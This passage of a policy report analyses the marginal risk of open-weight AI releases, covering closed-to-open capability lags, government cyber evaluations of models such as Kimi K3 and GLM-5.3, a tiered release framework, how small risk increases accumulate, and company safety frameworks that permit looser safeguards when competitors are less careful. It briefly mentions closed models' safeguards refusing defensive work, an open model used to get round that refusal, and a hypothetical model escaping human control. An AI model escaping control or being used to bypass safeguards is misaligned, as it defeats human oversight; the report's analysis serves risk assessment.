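| CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
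| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

These estimates use different tests, so the table can't show a precise trend. AISI's two cyber figures are more comparable, and they suggest that the lag has shortened since 2025. GLM-5.2 has a range because its lag varied by task. It matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it did only as well as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the long attack weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

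A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking that AISI had ever measured, and a model from just before such a jump is much weaker than one from just after. That July, the two institutes tested Kimi K3, then the stronger open model, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

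The lag between closed and open models sets the length of NTIA's "policymaking runway", the early warning that closed models give about open ones. Based on AISI's lag of four to seven months, open models would be expected to match the closed models' jump of April 2026 between August and November. The evidence on whether they did is mixed. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench in August, close to the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai ran its own test with a different set-up. On Barry's broader index, GLM-5.3 is further behind, at about the level closed models had reached early in the year, before the jump.

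Every lag in the table is shorter than the year or more that the Active Site trial took. Equally capable open weights could therefore easily be available before a similar trial of a new closed model produced results, so a government would have to base its preparations on quicker tests.

### Hacking and defence in 2026

In 2024, Kapoor's group judged the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection to be low, partly because it assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. However, the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting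 off alarms.

Open models now find software flaws about as well as closed models, but they are still well behind at turning flaws into working attacks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reports 84.5% for its open model GLM-5.3, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, against 78.0 for Fable 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

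There is little evidence from real attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model carry out actions, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model. The report shows that attackers use openly available AI tools, but not that open weights made this attack possible or more damaging.

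Open models have also been used for defence. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models. According to Axios, it did so after safeguards on leading US models prevented them from helping. Z.ai has also used its models to search for flaws in other people's software. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, by Z.ai's own count. These discoveries protect users only if the flaws are then fixed.

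The assumption that defenders have better tools than attackers now holds only for some defenders. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Registered defenders therefore have an advantage over attackers who depend on open weights. Other defenders must choose between closed models that may refuse their requests and open models that attackers can use too. For finding flaws, the best closed models no longer seem better than GLM-5.3, at least on Z.ai's figures.

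Price may also affect the balance between attackers and defenders. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Cheaper runs let attackers make more attempts and defenders check more of their own code.

### A framework from an open-weight developer

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, proposed rules for deciding how much testing an open release needs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, tie the amount of scrutiny to the model's distance from the best closed models:

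- A model that exceeds the closed frontier gets the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards.
- A model level with the frontier gets standardized tests, and its developers follow shared safety guidance.
- A model well below the frontier needs only simplified testing and self-governance by developers and the community.

This applies marginal risk in practice by concentrating effort on releases that might introduce new capabilities. But distance from the closed frontier is only one of the comparisons that matter. Although GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models, CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world. Under a rule based on the closed frontier, such a model could receive little scrutiny even though it gives people a new level of ability without enforceable safeguards.

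Other parts of the framework partly correct for this. Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They also consider worst-case testing necessary before release. The monitoring in the top tier is harder to defend, since they accept that a developer can't see how people use downloaded weights. They suggest indirect signs instead, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services.

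Tse and colleagues also write that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. They take this from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, so it doesn't cover evaluations from 2026. CAISI and AISI now make such comparisons regularly, but mostly of what models can do, which is only one part of marginal risk.

Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. On August 14, 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. It let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last. eWeek reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

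The delay gave the partners time to find problems while Z.ai could still change the model or cancel the release. It was short compared with the months of warning that closed models provide, and when it ended, Z.ai lost all control at once. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and linked to 37 compressed copies of the model.

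## Which baseline should count, and can small increases add up?

Under NTIA's third condition, each open-weight release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so every release in a long series could pass while the total risk kept climbing. Tse and colleagues, whose framework ties scrutiny to a model's distance from the closed frontier, acknowledge this problem. Comparing a release with what already exists is still the best way to tell whether stopping it would help. But the comparison can't show how much risk is too much, and some AI companies have adopted a version of it that could let them weaken the safeguards on their own models.

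### The case for comparing

A rule based on marginal risk stays in proportion to the harm it can prevent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason to use the method and describes a broad consensus in its favour. Such a rule also treats open models no more harshly than comparable systems, which was NTIA's reason for wanting it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies similar reasoning to safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. It considers these frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than an equally effective alternative to existing tools.

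Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Expected harm is roughly N × p × D: attempts, chance of success and damage per success. Nobody knows N or D for a biological attack. But if a new model changes only the chance of success, from p₀ to p₁, the unknowns cancel:

(N × p₁ × D) / (N × p₀ × D) = p₁ / p₀

An experiment that estimates the two chances can therefore show that a model doubles the risk, even if the original risk is unknown. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They argue that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little data for estimating their absolute probability.

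The shortcut has two weaknesses. N and D cancel only if the release doesn't change them, and wider access might. A ratio also doesn't show whether the risk is tolerable, because a negligible risk is still negligible when doubled.

### Before AI or after AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, though the label is a little loose because people already had chatbots then. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models that people can already use. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

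Trials that compare AI with internet search use something close to a pre-AI baseline, while OpenAI's gpt-oss study used a post-AI one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a pre-AI baseline. Analysts first use historical rates and past incidents to estimate each step of an attack without language models, then estimate what the models add. The procedure has to change for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because that risk has no pre-AI baseline.

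The choice of baseline matters more as releases accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success before AI, and that each of ten releases makes success 20% more likely than the release before it did.

| Release | Attacker's chance | Increase over the previous release | Increase since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1st | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
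| 5th | 2.5% | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 9th | 5.2% | 0.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 10th | 6.2% | 1.0 point | 5.2 points |

No single release adds more than about one point to the attacker's chance of success, yet by the end the attacker is six times as likely to succeed. Both columns of increases are correct. Someone deciding whether to block the tenth release needs to know that blocking it would prevent a one-point increase, but the total increase of 5.2 points is the relevant figure for deciding whether the whole trend is acceptable.

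A tighter limit on each release doesn't solve the problem. If a regulator blocked any model that raised the chance of success by more than 15% over the previous one, all ten releases would fail. But if developers split each upgrade into two smaller ones, each raising the chance by about 9.5%, all twenty would pass and the attacker's chance of success would still reach 6.2%. Frequent releases would have the same effect even if no developer were trying to evade the rule.

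Limiting the increase per year would stop the splitting, but the limit would have to apply to all developers together. If five companies each raised the risk by 10% in a year, and each built on the others' progress, the total risk would rise by 61%.

The example holds defences constant, which is a big assumption. Bengio and colleagues point out that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Without data on attackers' real success rates, nobody can say whether risk has risen as models have improved.

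### Would a fixed limit work?

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk. Otherwise, small increases could add up until someone unknowingly released an unacceptably dangerous model, which they call a "boiling frog" scenario. In the example, a fixed limit of 3% would allow six releases and stop the seventh, which takes the attacker to 3.6%. Developers could not avoid the limit by splitting upgrades into smaller steps, because it applies to the level reached rather than the size of each step.

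But hardly anyone has set such a limit for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning about accumulation, but its section on open-weight models drops the call for a fixed level. It presents marginal risk as one possible approach and describes the estimates as complex and context-dependent. It also notes that companies' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

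Other industries set absolute limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Such limits are easier to set for aircraft than for AI, because an aircraft does one job and engineers have decades of records on how aircraft fail. *MARIA* (2025), a method for assessing AI systems that replace existing ones, relies on comparison because absolute thresholds are "rarely workable in practice".

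Limiting the total increase in risk since a fixed date would partly address the problem of small increases adding up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a threshold in roughly this form, under which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. If the baseline moves up with every new model, however, such a rule limits only each individual increase and not the total. Trials that include an internet-only group could supply some of the evidence needed to measure increases from a fixed pre-AI baseline, though each trial covers only part of an attack.

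A limit of either kind also gives little guidance once the risk has passed it. Suppose that existing open-weight models have already taken the attacker to 4% and the limit is 3%. Blocking another equivalent model leaves the attacker at 4%, and nobody can recall the earlier ones. The remaining option is defence, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or fixing software flaws faster. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For open weights, most of that preparation has to happen outside the model and start early. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether growing capabilities have changed the right threshold for release.

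In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at Berkeley object to using earlier open releases as the baseline. They call this a "slippery slope" and warn that comparing new models with existing ones could let risk grow exponentially. A rule that allows a 15% increase per release would permit exponential growth, while one that allows half a point per release would permit only linear growth. Neither rule caps the total increase, so the objection applies to both.

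This objection counts against NTIA's third condition if officials treat a small increase as enough reason to allow a release. The increase could still be worth measuring, and the Berkeley group itself thinks comparing a new language model with others could be valuable.

European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones in a way that keeps risk from creeping up. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This makes sense when a new train replaces an old one. But an open-weight model joins the older models instead of replacing them, so an equally strict rule would bar any release that added any risk, however useful the model was.

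### If others are just as dangerous

There is also the moral objection that people who endanger lives can't usually excuse themselves by pointing out that others do the same. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

In the aviation case, though, a proper marginal analysis leads to the same conclusion as the moral argument. A second careless airline puts its own passengers in danger, so its marginal risk is large. The same is true of many AI risks. Williams and colleagues note that harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of people using careless models. They also consider a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the two risks are independent, a second such model would nearly double the chance that at least one escapes.

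Misuse is harder, because an attacker can swap one model for another. Suppose two equally capable open-weight models are available, and either would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 6%. Removing only one would leave the chance at 6%, so each model has zero marginal risk when measured against the other, even though together they account for the whole increase of five percentage points.

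Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable anyway.

NTIA's caveat, that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make releasing another one wise, applies here. The usual reply is that restricting one release achieves little while equivalents remain available, which is correct about the consequences of restricting one model at a time. A government that blocked only the second of the two models would take a useful tool from legitimate users and leave the attacker at 6%. But a rule that stopped both before release would have kept the attacker at 1%.

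The coordination objection is that marginal analysis takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed, so each developer can truthfully conclude that holding back alone would change little, even where holding back together would change a lot. A common standard may be out of reach, because it would have to cover every developer able to publish an equivalent model, including those in China, and be in place before the first release. Still, a finding of low marginal risk doesn't show that such a standard would be pointless, and officials who look only at single releases will never examine whether it would help.

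### Company policies that depend on competitors

Closed-model developers face the same temptation. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | The comparison in its framework, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
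| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must confirm this rigorously, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust its recommended security levels if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
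| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It asks whether a model gives material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

These clauses had become more permissive in at least two cases. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and OpenAI's first framework had no such clause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still lists the versions that Williams and colleagues examined for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies revise these documents often, so the table records policies as of October 2025, not current policy. A clause that permits weaker safeguards also does not show that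 a company has weakened them.

Under a literal reading of Meta's wording, neither of the two equivalent models would be critical, because the catastrophe could still happen if either one were unavailable. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

To use clauses like Anthropic's and OpenAI's responsibly, a company has to establish that the rival model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025 while still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, and a company knows much less about a competitor's closed model than about its own. The first two points are easier to establish when the rival model is open-weight,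 because anyone can test it and try to remove its safeguards.

Misuse risk would remain the same only if attackers knew about the rival model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question all three assumptions. An attacker may know only the most famous model, or may lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model easily. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone.

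An open release can therefore raise risk in ways that tests of the released model would miss. Suppose a developer publishes a dangerous open-weight model, and a closed-model company cites it to justify relaxing its own filters. People who could never have run the open model could then get similar help from a familiar website. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer offers limited reassurance, because almost any filter is more protective than safeguards that users can remove.
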